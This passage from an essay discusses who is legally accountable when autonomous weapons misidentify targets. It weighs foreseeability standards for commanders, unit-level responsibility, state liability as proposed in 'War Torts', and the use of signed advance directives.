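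Miller replies that this is true of all military technology. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault, the crew who relied on it have probably broken no law. The excuse also works only once, because after the first accident the commander knows about the problem and must act.

This reply is less convincing for software than for bombs. If 500 munitions run the same program, several may make the same mistake on the first night, before anyone has investigated it. A neural network may also make a different mistake each time, such as misidentifying a tractor on Monday and a bus with skis on its roof on Thursday. Whether the second mistake was foreseeable depends on how specifically the commander must have foreseen it. She could have foreseen every error if it is enough to know that the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, but hardly any if she must have foreseen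 the particular kind of error. Courts would have to choose a standard between these two, and Miller does not suggest one.

Those who believe that a gap remains can also reply to Hepworth and colleagues that a chain of decisions shows that people were involved but not that any of them was at fault. The engineers, the testers, the staff and the commander may each have acted reasonably even though the family was killed. Hepworth and colleagues want accountability to rest with the whole military unit, which makes it harder to say which person should answer for the deaths. The UN human rights office also raised concerns about accountability before the November treaty conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

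Part of this gap predates autonomous weapons, because people also make honest mistakes and the law has never made every wrongful death in war a crime. Accountability does not always require a criminal conviction, since an army can remove a commander for poor judgement and a state can compensate the victims. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes making states liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty. That seems the best remedy for unforeseeable errors, since the state chose to use the weapon.

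Advance directives could make it easier to prosecute commanders for foreseeable errors, because a signed directive is evidence of what the commander knew. This also gives commanders a reason to keep the wording vague or avoid reading the test report. An army could prevent that by printing the weapon's error rates, including the types of vehicle it most often misidentifies, above the signature line.
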